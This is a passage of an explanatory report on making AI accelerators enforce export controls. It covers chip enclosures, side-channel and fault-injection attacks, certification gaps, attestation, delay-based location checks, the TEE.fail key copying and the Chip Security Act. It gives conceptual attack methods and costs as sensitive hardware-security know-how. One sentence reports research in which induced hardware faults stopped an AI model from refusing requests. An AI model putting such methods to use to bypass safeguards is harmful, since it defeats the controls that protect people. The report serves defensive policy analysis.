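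An enclosure around the chip itself has other advantages. The maker can fit it early in the supply chain, before anyone can divert the chips, and an attacker would probably need laboratory tools to defeat it, such as a focused ion beam, which edits circuits at microscopic scale. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding a larger enclosure to keep those tools away from the chip. Enclosing each tray looks like the best option, because a technician can replace a whole tray without opening it. A repair centre that both sides trust could then repair the faulty tray and fit a new enclosure.

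### The cost of a false alarm

Even a low rate of false alarms can disable many devices in a large fleet. Suppose each device has one false trigger per 1,000 device-years. Among 100,000 devices, false alarms would disable 100 a year. If attackers also opened ten devices that year and the sensors caught all of them, ten of every eleven alarms would still be false.

At $30,000 each, 100 accelerators cost $3 million, or 0.1% of the price of the whole fleet. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a total cost increase of 1% to 2% ordinarily and about 5% if a regulation required it. Developers could therefore afford this rate of false alarms on its own. But if each device had ten independent sensors that could each destroy the chip, all with the same false-trigger rate, developers would lose about 1,000 accelerators a year, and about 4% of the fleet over four years.

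Many false alarms at once would be worse. A cooling failure or power surge can affect a whole building, and if it triggered the sensors in 10,000 accelerators, the owner would lose $300 million. Anyone who could interfere with a rival's cooling could cause this deliberately.

All of this gives designers a strong reason to make the sensors less sensitive. They might accept a wider temperature range, ignore small changes in the mesh or wait for several abnormal readings in a row before responding. Each adjustment also makes it easier for an attacker to avoid detection.

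A response in two stages would ease the conflict. Any single alarm could erase the keys, and the maker could reload them after an inspection. The accelerator could be permanently destroyed only when two sensors with no common cause of error were both triggered, such as one that detects a broken mesh and one that detects light inside the case. Overheating in the building would then erase keys but not destroy accelerators. But an attacker who disabled one of the two sensors could save the accelerator, so this design suits an inspected data centre better than a smuggler's warehouse.

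When a PUF cover raises a false alarm, the device fails to start. To keep to one failure per 1,000 device-years, a server that restarts once a week could fail only once in 52,000 starts, and a drone that starts ten times a day only once in about 3.7 million. Temperature tests on three covers can't establish a rate that low. A maker would need to test millions of starts, many of them in extreme heat and cold, before promising that rate to a drone's owner.

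## Testing a chip against someone who holds it

Most control chips have no sealed enclosure, and even a good enclosure only delays an owner who can afford to ruin a few devices, so the chip itself has to withstand direct attack. In 1996 the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn collected examples of such attacks in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*. Attackers were routinely breaking smart cards, and a security processor that a government signals agency had described as the most secure generally available turned out to be vulnerable. Anderson and Kuhn concluded that trusting tamper resistance is problematic.

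An attacker can measure a chip while it works, disturb it to cause a mistake, or open it and work on the circuits directly. Opening the chip usually costs the most, but some versions of each attack are now cheap enough for a hobbyist.

### Reading a key from power use

A transistor draws extra current when it switches, so a chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is handling. The changing current also produces a weak electromagnetic field around the chip. Someone who records either side channel may learn a key without opening or marking the chip.

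A single recording of a chip's power use is mostly noise, but in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed how to recover a key by applying statistics to many recordings. The attacker records many operations that use the same key, guesses a small piece of that key, and predicts the value one internal bit would have had in each operation if the guess were right. The recordings match the predictions on average only when the guess is correct.

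Averaging *n* recordings reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so a signal one hundredth as strong as the noise begins to show after about 10,000 recordings. The attacker can also guess the key eight bits at a time, which takes at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, attempts for a 128-bit key, whereas guessing the whole key at once could take 2<sup>128</sup>. Kocher and colleagues noted that a basic recording device cost less than $400. The work requires some knowledge of electronics and statistics, though software now does much of the analysis.

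The main countermeasure is masking, in which the chip splits each secret value into random shares and computes on each separately. No single share reveals anything about the secret, so the attacker has to combine several noisy measurements. In an idealised model, a key that takes 1,000 recordings to recover without masking takes about a million with two shares and a billion with three. Masking requires a steady supply of random numbers, and the extra circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of shares. Even two shares can make an encryption circuit at least twice as large.

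An owner can collect a million recordings in 17 minutes if the chip performs 1,000 operations a second on request. A designer can make masking far more effective by limiting how often the chip uses its key. A device that signs one attestation report an hour produces only 8,760 signatures a year, though an honest operator may have to wait up to an hour to repeat a failed check. The surest protection is to keep no secret on the chip, as in Petrie's main off-switch design, but a device that has to prove its identity needs one.

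### Making a chip err

Chips sometimes make errors without any attacker. *SoK*, a survey of fault injection (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a voting system that counted 4,096 extra votes after a cosmic ray struck it. That number is 2<sup>12</sup>, which is how much a binary count increases when its thirteenth bit from the right changes from 0 to 1.

An attacker with physical access can deliberately cause errors in a chip. Each signal in a digital circuit has to settle before the next tick of the chip's clock. A drop in voltage slows the signals down, and an irregular clock can make the next tick come too early. Either way, the chip may store a value before it is correct. An electromagnetic pulse has a similar effect on a smaller area, while a laser produces current inside the silicon and can change a stored bit directly. If the wrong value is the result of a signature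 check, the chip may run firmware that it should have rejected.

Liu and colleagues estimated equipment costs from retail prices and published experiments. They took each success rate from a different experiment:

| Method | Equipment cost | Reported success rate | Area affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock disturbance | $50 to $600 | 1.4% | Often the whole chip |
| Electromagnetic pulse | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% | The region near the coil |
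| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | About 100% | As little as one bit on some older chips |

The rates give only a loose ranking because the experiments used different chips. In other work that Liu and colleagues cite, clock disturbances succeeded every time on a device the researchers already understood well. Precision takes skill as well as money, and an attacker may spend weeks learning how one chip model behaves.

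A low success rate also gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 1.4% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 76%, and an owner can leave a machine running overnight to make that many.

If a chip locks itself permanently after ten failed checks, the owner's chance of freeing it falls to about 13%. Attacking 10,000 chips would then free about 1,300 and ruin the other 8,700. At $30,000 per chip, the owner would lose about $200,000 in hardware for every chip freed. For the limit to work, the chip has to record each attempt before it makes the check, because many failed disturbances restart the chip and would otherwise leave no record. But an honest owner with an unreliable power supply could also use up the ten attempts, so there must be a safe way to reset the count.

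Designers can also add sensors that stop the chip when its voltage or clock looks wrong, or have it check each signature twice. Two independent checks would reduce a 1.4% success rate to about 1 in 5,000, but a disturbance that affects both in the same way would cancel much of that benefit. Designers can also use lockstep, in which two or more processors run the same instructions and compare results. Petrie and Aarne include lockstep and protection against voltage disturbances among the features their guarantee processor should have. Lockstep at least doubles the size of the processor it protects, which would be impractical for a whole accelerator but matters much less for a small control processor.

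Liu and colleagues list smart meters, car controllers, cryptocurrency wallets and a Starlink satellite terminal among the devices that researchers have attacked by inducing faults. The Starlink attack, from 2022, resembles what a compliance device would face. Lennert Wouters, a Belgian security researcher, had the terminal in his possession and used about $25 worth of parts to disturb its voltage. This made the signature check in its boot ROM fail, so he could run his own code. SpaceX released an update that made the attack harder but couldn't correct the boot ROM.

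*FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from November, found that hardware faults could stop an AI model on an edge device from refusing requests without changing the stored software.

### Opening the package

Until the early 2000s, researchers mostly divided physical attacks into those that left the chip closed and those that required contact with its wiring. Sergei Skorobogatov's doctoral thesis, *Semi-invasive attacks* (2005), described a cheaper approach between the two. The attacker opens the package to expose the silicon but leaves the chip's protective surface layer intact and makes no electrical contact with the wires. The attacker can then disturb the transistors with light and use imaging to see some of what they are doing.

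The first attack of this kind, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer, according to Liu and colleagues. It caused random faults, so the attacker had little control over the result. At the other extreme, researchers have used a million-dollar X-ray beam to change a single transistor. Opening the package takes care and can destroy the chip.

A fully invasive attack works because a chip has to store its data and move it along wires. A specialist with a microscope and very fine needles can read a signal directly from a wire. A focused ion beam can cut a wire or add a new one, which might disconnect a sensor or force a licence check to return the same result every time. Chipmakers use the same machines to find faults in prototypes, and commercial laboratories rent them out by the hour, so an attacker doesn't have to buy one. Working out which of billions of transistors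 matter is harder and can take specialists months.

A designer can defend against these attacks by covering the chip's wiring with a fine mesh that detects cuts, like the mesh in a sealed enclosure. The mesh takes up a metal layer that could otherwise carry useful signals. Encrypting the chip's internal memory makes any data an attacker reads from it less useful, but adds circuitry and delay. Light sensors are small and cheap, but they protect only the areas near them.

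A mesh over the wiring also protects only one side of the chip. Makers usually mount large accelerators face down, with the back of the silicon against the cooler. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an attacker can reach the transistors optically from the back, where no wiring covers them.

The published experiments don't show how well laser attacks would work on a leading accelerator. Liu and colleagues describe single-bit laser faults on chips with 45-nanometre features, and the method had limitations even at that size. The H100 is made on a process labelled 4 nanometres, so one laser spot would cover many transistors. This makes a precise change harder, but a crude one might still disrupt a check. A separate control chip may also use an older process with larger features, which would make it easier to attack than the accelerator it controls.

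### Why attackers have the advantage

Any stored key, like a key derived from a PUF, is exposed whenever the chip uses it. Updates can't change the hardware, and the designer has to finish it before most of the attacks on it exist. The designer also has to anticipate every method that could work, because the attacker needs only one.

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from its RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar. The chip had secure boot and detectors for voltage disturbances. Nobody won in the first month, so the company doubled the prize. By January 2025 it had announced four winners, and researchers it had hired separately had found a fifth attack. Two of the five attacks used voltage disturbances, and the others used an electromagnetic pulse, a laser and a focused ion beam.

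Raspberry Pi paid all four winners in full, published the results and later released a revised chip that fixed several of the flaws. Those fixes were in hardware, so owners of the original chip couldn't get them through an update. An evaluator who stopped after one month of testing might have concluded that the chip was secure. A cheap microcontroller is easier to attack than IBM's sealed modules, but many computing modules in drones and robots have no stronger protection.

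The best reply is Ansari's point that laboratory attacks are hard to repeat across thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne write that scaling up a hardware attack depends on how often it succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how long each chip takes. Suppose a team of specialists needs three working days to open and alter one accelerator. A company with 20 such teams would need six years to alter 10,000 accelerators, and by then the chips would have lost most of their value. A state with 100 teams could finish in a little over a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state that openly broke an agreement might assign thousands of technical experts to finding flaws, so 100 teams is not an extreme assumption.

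The reply is convincing for attacks that require opening every chip. It is much weaker for voltage disturbances, because once a specialist has worked out the method, a small circuit board may be able to repeat it automatically. Sellers of modified game consoles have built a business on such boards. A laboratory that reads the boot ROM code out of a single chip and finds a programming mistake may also be able to attack every other chip of that model with software alone.

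Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker might need only one device to steal sensitive data. A test report should therefore give the cost of the first successful attack separately from the cost of each repetition.

### Scoring an attack

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, laboratories score how hard an attack is. They add up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to the device and equipment the attack requires, with harder attacks scoring higher. The chip's rating depends on the easiest attack the laboratory can find.

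The example below uses the points in the standard's general evaluation method. The attack takes one to two months and requires an expert, specialised equipment, and some design information that the maker shares only under an agreement. An outsider needs repeated access to the chip for more than a month without being caught.

| Factor | Outsider | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Time: up to two months | 7 | 7 |
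| Expertise: expert | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the design: restricted | 3 | 3 |
| Access: difficult for the outsider, unlimited for the owner | 10 | 0 |
| Equipment: specialised | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

A chip earns the top rating, resistance to "high" attack potential, if every attack found scores at least 25. This chip passes against the outsider, but the same attack scores only 20 when the owner carries it out, so the chip then resists only "moderate" attack potential. Anyone who relies on a Common Criteria rating for a compliance device should therefore check whether the evaluator assumed that the attacker owns it.

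Evaluators of smart cards and similar chips use a more detailed version. It scores the work of finding an attack separately from that of repeating it, and counts how many sample chips the attacker needs. This closely matches the earlier cost model, in which *F* was the one-off cost and *c* the cost per device. But it then adds the two scores, and a total of 31 points earns the top rating. A chip that is very hard to attack the first time and easy afterwards can therefore score as well as one that is moderately hard every time. A regulator worried about large fleets would much prefer the second chip, so it should ask for both scores as well as the total.

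The points also depend on judgement, and two laboratories may disagree about whether a task needs an expert or only a proficient engineer. Scores also fall as equipment gets cheaper. For example, a laser setup that counted as custom-built ten years ago may now be available from a catalogue.

### What the FIPS levels require

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, sets out fixed requirements instead of adding up points. Its physical requirements for hardware have four levels:

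| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | An opaque covering, with seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases secrets if someone opens a cover, and protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases secrets at once, active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, and protection against induced faults |

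A certificate's overall level can understate a module's physical security, because it is the lowest level the module reaches in any area the laboratory assesses, including firmware, user roles and self-tests. A 2003 record of IBM's 4758 coprocessor, which the software company Cryptsoft copied from NIST's database, lists Level 3 overall but Level 4 for physical security.

Very few products reach an overall Level 4. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four, from IBM and Private Machines, an American hardware security company. The list has since changed because certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard became historical on 21 September 2026, according to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*. That was the expiry date on NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for the IBM 4770, and *Certificate #4553*, for the older 4769. New US government purchases now require a FIPS 140-3 certificate, though the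 expiry doesn't make either device weaker.

Private Machines is the most likely current holder of a Level 4 certificate. NIST validated the company's ENFORCER R2 on 9 November 2026, and CyberSecTools' *Private Machines Inc*, a product directory, describes it as designed to meet FIPS 140-3 Level 4. NIST's summary list of active certificates, which had 771 entries in early December, doesn't give levels, so a buyer would need to check the level on the certificate itself. The IBM products that the list names from October 2024 onwards are software and storage modules, not the coprocessors, but a few hardware entries have no name and could be coprocessors.

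Certification is also slow. The ENFORCER R2 was already waiting for review in September 2025, 14 months before its validation, according to the *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on sec-certs, a site that tracks security certificates. Each certificate covers only specific versions of a product. The IBM 4770's certificate lists ten hardware part numbers and the exact firmware for each. If a maker releases an urgent fix, owners may have to choose between the certified firmware and the safer one until the laboratory and NIST approve the update.

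Even Level 4 leaves gaps for a compliance device. The standard requires the module to erase its secrets but not to disable an accelerator. Side-channel defences may also go untested. The IBM 4770's certificate marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks", the FIPS 140-2 category for power analysis and induced faults, as not applicable. IBM may well have built in defences against these attacks, but the Level 4 rating isn't evidence that anyone tested them. FIPS 140-3 has a section on side channels, but NIST's 2020 supplement on the subject contained no approved tests. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) describes the levels as qualitative, and neither requires a reliability test nor offers a warranty.

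### Certified devices that failed

The best-known attack on a top-rated module left the enclosure untouched, so the mesh and sensors had nothing to detect. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, researchers at the University of Cambridge, extracted keys from an IBM 4758 running IBM's software for cash machines. They found that a series of commands, each permitted on its own, made the module release keys in a form weak enough to crack. The attack required about 20 minutes with the device, one employee's permission to load parts of keys, and a standard $995 circuit board that took about two days to crack the keys.

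IBM replied that the physical safeguards and authorisation rules in a real bank would prevent the attack, and released corrected software early in 2002. The reply was reasonable for a bank, where a thief would need an insider's help. Those safeguards wouldn't protect a compliance device, because its owner is the insider and decides who has permission to do what.

The certificates had not covered the cash-machine software, which was the part that failed. A 1999 certificate for one model of the 4758, also in Cryptsoft's copy of the NIST records, lists only "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1", the lowest layers of the module's start-up code, and the cash-machine software ran above them. A compliance device would have the same gap if its certificate covered the chip and its secure boot but not the licensing program. That program has to accept licences, updates and requests for reports from the owner, so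 it needs to be tested with unexpected combinations of valid commands as well as with invalid commands.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson found a different gap in two Visa-approved card terminals that were common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Each terminal had sensors that would erase its keys if someone opened it, but card details and PINs travelled unencrypted along a connection that the sensors didn't fully protect. The researchers could record this data with simple, cheap tools and brief access to the terminal, then use it to copy the card's magnetic stripe.

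The terminals' designers had protected the bank's keys but neglected the customer's PIN. Drimer and colleagues blamed the certification system as well as the designers. The manufacturers chose and paid the testing laboratories, the reports were secret, and the banks and shops that relied on the approvals had little way to check them.

Ingenico replied that the attack required specialist knowledge and that criminals couldn't reproduce it on a large scale. In October that year Joel Brenner, then head of US counterintelligence, said that a criminal gang had tampered with hundreds of card terminals in Europe during or shortly after manufacture. The gang didn't necessarily use the Cambridge method, but by tampering with the terminals before delivery, it avoided having to attack them one by one in shops.

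A control chip that signs false readings fails the same way as the card terminals. Its key is safe, but the count arrives on an exposed wire. An evaluator asked only to check that the key is protected would have no reason to test that wire. Whoever commissions the evaluation should therefore list the count, the clock and the stored licence, along with the key, among the things the chip must protect.

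## Checking devices remotely

A certificate describes a chip model as a laboratory tested it. A regulator also needs to know whether a particular chip on another continent still runs approved firmware and remains where its owner promised to keep it. Attestation checks the firmware, but location needs a separate check because a chip works the same way in every country.

### An attestation exchange

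To check an accelerator in Malaysia, a regulator could send it a challenge, a long random number that nobody has used before. The chip adds this number to the hashes of its firmware, signs the resulting report with its private key and sends it back. Without the challenge, the owner could save a good report in January, change the firmware in February and keep sending the January report.

The chip also sends a certificate in which the maker vouches that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. The maker's signing key usually has its own certificate, and the chain of certificates continues up to a root certificate that the regulator already trusts. The regulator checks every signature in the chain and whether the maker has revoked any of the certificates. It then checks the signature on the report, confirms that the report contains the right challenge, and compares the hashes with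 a list of approved values.

If everything matches, the regulator knows that someone with a genuine chip's private key signed those hashes after the challenge went out. To conclude anything more, the regulator has to assume that the key has never left the chip and that nobody altered the firmware in memory after the chip recorded the hashes. The exchange also doesn't show what the accelerator is computing or for whom. The hashes and keys would stay the same if a Chinese company rented the Malaysian chip over the internet.

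Makers normally supply the list of approved values, since they know what each release should contain. If the maker's server does the comparison and returns only a pass or a fail, the regulator has to trust the maker not to approve a release that lacks the control. A regulator could keep its own list and examine each release before adding it, but then an honest company that installed an urgent security fix would fail the check until the regulator added that release.

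The internet address on the reply is poor evidence of where the chip is. An owner can pass the messages through a computer in another country, and the regulator will see that computer's address. The signature will still be valid because the chip produced it.

### Measuring distance by delay

In the law-journal note *Chip Wall*, Shao (2026) sorts location methods by whether they rely on the device's own report, the layout of the network or delay. A device could report its position from GPS, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and that attackers can fake them. Methods that infer a position from the network have to cope with owners who disguise the route their traffic takes.

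Delay is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the challenge and times the reply. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark must satisfy

*d* ≤ *vt*/2.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 km. Radio links and some newer hollow fibres carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator who expects a well-funded smuggler should allow for the higher speed.

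| Round trip | Greatest distance through ordinary fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

For example, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory. If a chip replies to the landmark in under 19 milliseconds, it can't be in Hainan on an ordinary fibre connection. If it replies in under 12 milliseconds, it can't be there on any connection, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip elsewhere in peninsular Malaysia could easily meet either limit, even with cable detours and delays from network equipment.

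Verifying that a chip is in northern Vietnam is much harder, because Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border and a signal can cover that distance and return in 1.4 milliseconds. The landmark would have to be in the same data centre as the chip, or very close to it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, acknowledges in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the method is much less precise than GPS, but considers it precise enough to help enforce export controls. That judgement is fair for Malaysia, but not for every country on a smuggling route.

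The delay also includes the time the chip takes to sign. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit, so a 50-millisecond signature would add 5,000 km and make the result almost useless. The regulator could subtract the shortest time this model of chip needs to sign, but an owner who found a way to make the chip sign 5 milliseconds faster could then hide it 500 km further away.

The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published a better solution, called distance bounding, in 1993. Before the timing starts, the chip chooses a secret random number and sends the landmark a hash of it, so that it can't change the number later. The landmark then sends its own random number, and the chip immediately combines the two and returns the result. The landmark times only this exchange. Afterwards, the chip reveals its secret number and signs a record of everything. A relay computer near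 the landmark can't give the quick reply for the chip, because it doesn't know the chip's number. Existing accelerators would probably need new firmware to do this.

An owner can always add delay to a chip's replies but can't remove it, so a regulator should use delay only to set a maximum distance, never to estimate an exact position. If software estimated the position by comparing delays from several landmarks, an owner could shift the estimate by delaying some of the replies. When delay sets only a maximum distance, delaying a reply just makes the chip look further away. Honest owners are still at risk, because a rival could congest their network connection and make their chips appear to have left the country.

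Copying the key defeats the method, because an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur can then reply on time for an accelerator in China. With thousands of copied keys, the same computer could reply for thousands of accelerators.

The landmarks are cheap by the standards of the chip industry. Transformer's September 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives IAPS's estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or at most $12.50 per chip per year if the system covered a million chips. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on H100s used servers that Google already rents out, so the landmarks may not need new equipment. The demonstration provided evidence that the method works when the owner cooperates, but it didn't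 test anyone who was trying to cheat.

### When no reply comes

A delay check only works on a chip that is switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method gives little information about chips being shipped or stored before installation. Smugglers often move chips at this stage. According to Transformer, shell companies usually import the chips legally, relabel them and send them on to China. Those chips might never have replied to a landmark.

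Installed chips also stop responding for legitimate reasons, such as repairs, network faults or a lack of customers. If 2% of a fleet of 100,000 are offline for these reasons on an ordinary day, the regulator has about 2,000 unresponsive chips to explain. A smuggler who has taken 200 others raises the total to only 2,200.

Waiting helps the regulator tell stolen chips from honest outages. If nine in ten honest outages end within a week, about 200 chips with honest owners and the 200 stolen ones will still be offline on the eighth day, so about half of the chips the regulator suspects will be stolen. But a week is long enough for the smuggler to fly the chips to China and install them. With a shorter wait, the regulator would have to investigate far more honest owners.

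IAPS suggests using delay checks as a first line of detection and following up anomalies with a video tour or a visit. The video tour is cheaper, but an owner could stage it or show the inspector AI-generated footage. The regulator could also penalize failures to respond, for instance by refusing to approve further sales to a company whose missing chips exceed a set share of its fleet. That would deter a cloud company that needs a new generation of chips every year or two, but not a shell company that planned to disappear after one shipment.

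### TEE.fail and the copied key

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 worth of equipment could copy its attestation key. An attacker with this key can forge reports that a remote verifier accepts as coming from a genuine, fully updated machine. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, a short notice of the work, states that trusted execution environments are meant to withstand attackers who control all of a system's software. The researchers attacked the hardware instead. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory modules, recorded the traffic, and recovered attestation keys from Intel machines that had every security update installed.

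An attacker can carry out the attack without opening a chip, but needs physical access and control of the server's software. The owner of a compliance device starts with both.

The weakness is that the processor's memory encryption produces the same output each time the same data is written to the same address. Someone who can't decrypt the memory can still tell when a value repeats. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the result as a dictionary that links encrypted values to the original ones. The encryption also lacks integrity protection, which would detect altered data, and freshness protection, which would detect old data put back in memory.

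Two attacks published shortly before TEE.fail exploited the same design in servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap, by some of the TEE.fail researchers, only read the memory traffic. Battering RAM, from a different group, interfered with the traffic using a device that cost about $50. Intel says both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the current type of memory, and Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 as affected. The TEE.fail researchers also recovered secret keys from software running under AMD's equivalent protection.

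The attack affects NVIDIA's accelerators indirectly, because their confidential mode depends on a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor. The researchers didn't extract the private key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU, and their device would not fit between the GPU and its memory, which are in the same package. But someone who can forge the processor's report can run an AI job without protection while the remote customer receives reports that look correct. The attack would defeat compliance code that ran on the main processor, such as a program that counted computations, but not a location check that used only the GPU's own key.

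Intel, AMD and NVIDIA treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, and Intel said in its notice that TEE.fail doesn't change its position. This is defensible when the customer mainly fears a remote hacker, or a dishonest employee in a data centre with guards and cameras. But a regulator can't rely on the same protection alone against the hardware's owner, who has the physical access these attacks require.

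Intel's notice includes no fix. Updates can make some software leak less, but they can't change the memory-encryption circuit in a finished processor. The first generation of Intel's SGX technology had the missing protection. It checked memory for changes (integrity) and for old data (freshness), but protected only about 128 megabytes at a time. Intel dropped those checks when it extended SGX to the hundreds of gigabytes that servers need. Anyone offered a repaired product would therefore need to know whether its memory encryption now includes both checks, how much memory they cover, and how much they slow the processor.

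If a verifier accepts reports from any genuine Intel machine, an attacker who copies one key can invent any number of machines. The verifier can limit the damage by requiring each machine on a known list to report under its own key. To impersonate 10,000 listed machines, the attacker then has to copy 10,000 keys, with physical work on each server. In the earlier cost model, this keeps *c*, the cost per device, from falling to zero, but because the equipment is reusable, *c* may be little more than the cost of a technician's time.

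### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, the most widely used system for checking AI accelerators remotely, began as a maintenance tool. NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025 to help data centres find overheating, faulty and underused GPUs. The program it runs on each server can only read data, so the service can't stop a smuggled chip from running.

Fleet Intelligence also performs an attestation exchange. NVIDIA says its own service checks the GPU's signed measurements daily or whenever the customer asks, and returns only a pass or a fail.

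The service offers attestation only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners of Hopper chips, which include the H100, can send readings but get no signed proof that the chip is genuine. Researchers who studied an H100 showed that it can produce signed reports, so the limit seems to be in the service, not the chip. This gap matters because smugglers have dealt in H100s for years.

The location data is less secure than the attestation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software estimates a GPU's location from its readings and network delay. NVIDIA describes signatures only on the integrity measurements. The agent's code is public, so customers can check what it collects, but it runs on a server that the customer controls. Unless something outside the server measures the delay, a dishonest owner might edit the agent to report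 false numbers. NVIDIA hasn't published enough about the location method for outsiders to judge how well it would resist such tampering.

NVIDIA has gradually required more customers to use the tool. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else, and NVIDIA didn't automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November NVIDIA extended the requirement to specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also continue to visit customers' sites.

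The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, about as many as a single leading training run uses and a small share of the millions NVIDIA has sold. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to companies that don't comply.

Losing access to new chips may be enough of a penalty for companies that intend to stay in business. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs. He also worried that the new export rules would slow down customers who had already passed every check. The tool is likely to make it harder for established cloud companies to lose track of their chips, or to pretend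 they have, but it does little to stop a buyer who never installs it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored a House version. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill covered high-performance chips in two export-control categories and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

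The duty to check has loosened since then. The original bill gave the government 180 days to implement the requirement. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, allows up to a year. It requires a mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible at the time. The Commerce Department would choose among the permitted mechanisms, which include delay checks and on-site audits.

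The delay check compares well with the alternatives on cost. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists the options as inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips. MIT Technology Review considers the signals the hardest to evade. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded that they were also the cheapest. This agrees with IAPS's estimates, since a landmark can check thousands of chips an hour, while an inspector has to travel to them. However, the cost advantage depends on owners connecting their chips, and a regulator would still have to pay someone to investigate those that don't respond.

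The chip industry has opposed the bill on practical grounds. In July 2025 two trade groups, TechNet and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA as a member, asked Congress to study whether tracking was feasible before legislating. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Critics of the original deadline pointed out that a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years. That argument is weak for delay checks, because they use a key that recent NVIDIA chips already contain. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that the firmware could be ready in six months.

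NVIDIA's representatives may have been more optimistic in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that they never put it in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm his account, and Foster wants the bill to pass, so NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that the company considers some form of tracking practical.

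By early November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Eastland reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the act in the final package. People familiar with the negotiations told her that its text had changed little. She wrote that the act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. It had already been through the negotiations in which the White House usually presses for final changes. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

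Even a perfect location check would miss customers who use the chips from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, according to The Standard. The department already began requiring licences in November 2026 for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to prevent this remote use.

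### The dispute over backdoors

Customers outside the United States worry that a chip able to prove its location to the US government might also give that government other kinds of control over it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Transformer suggests that the tracking bill helped prompt the concern.

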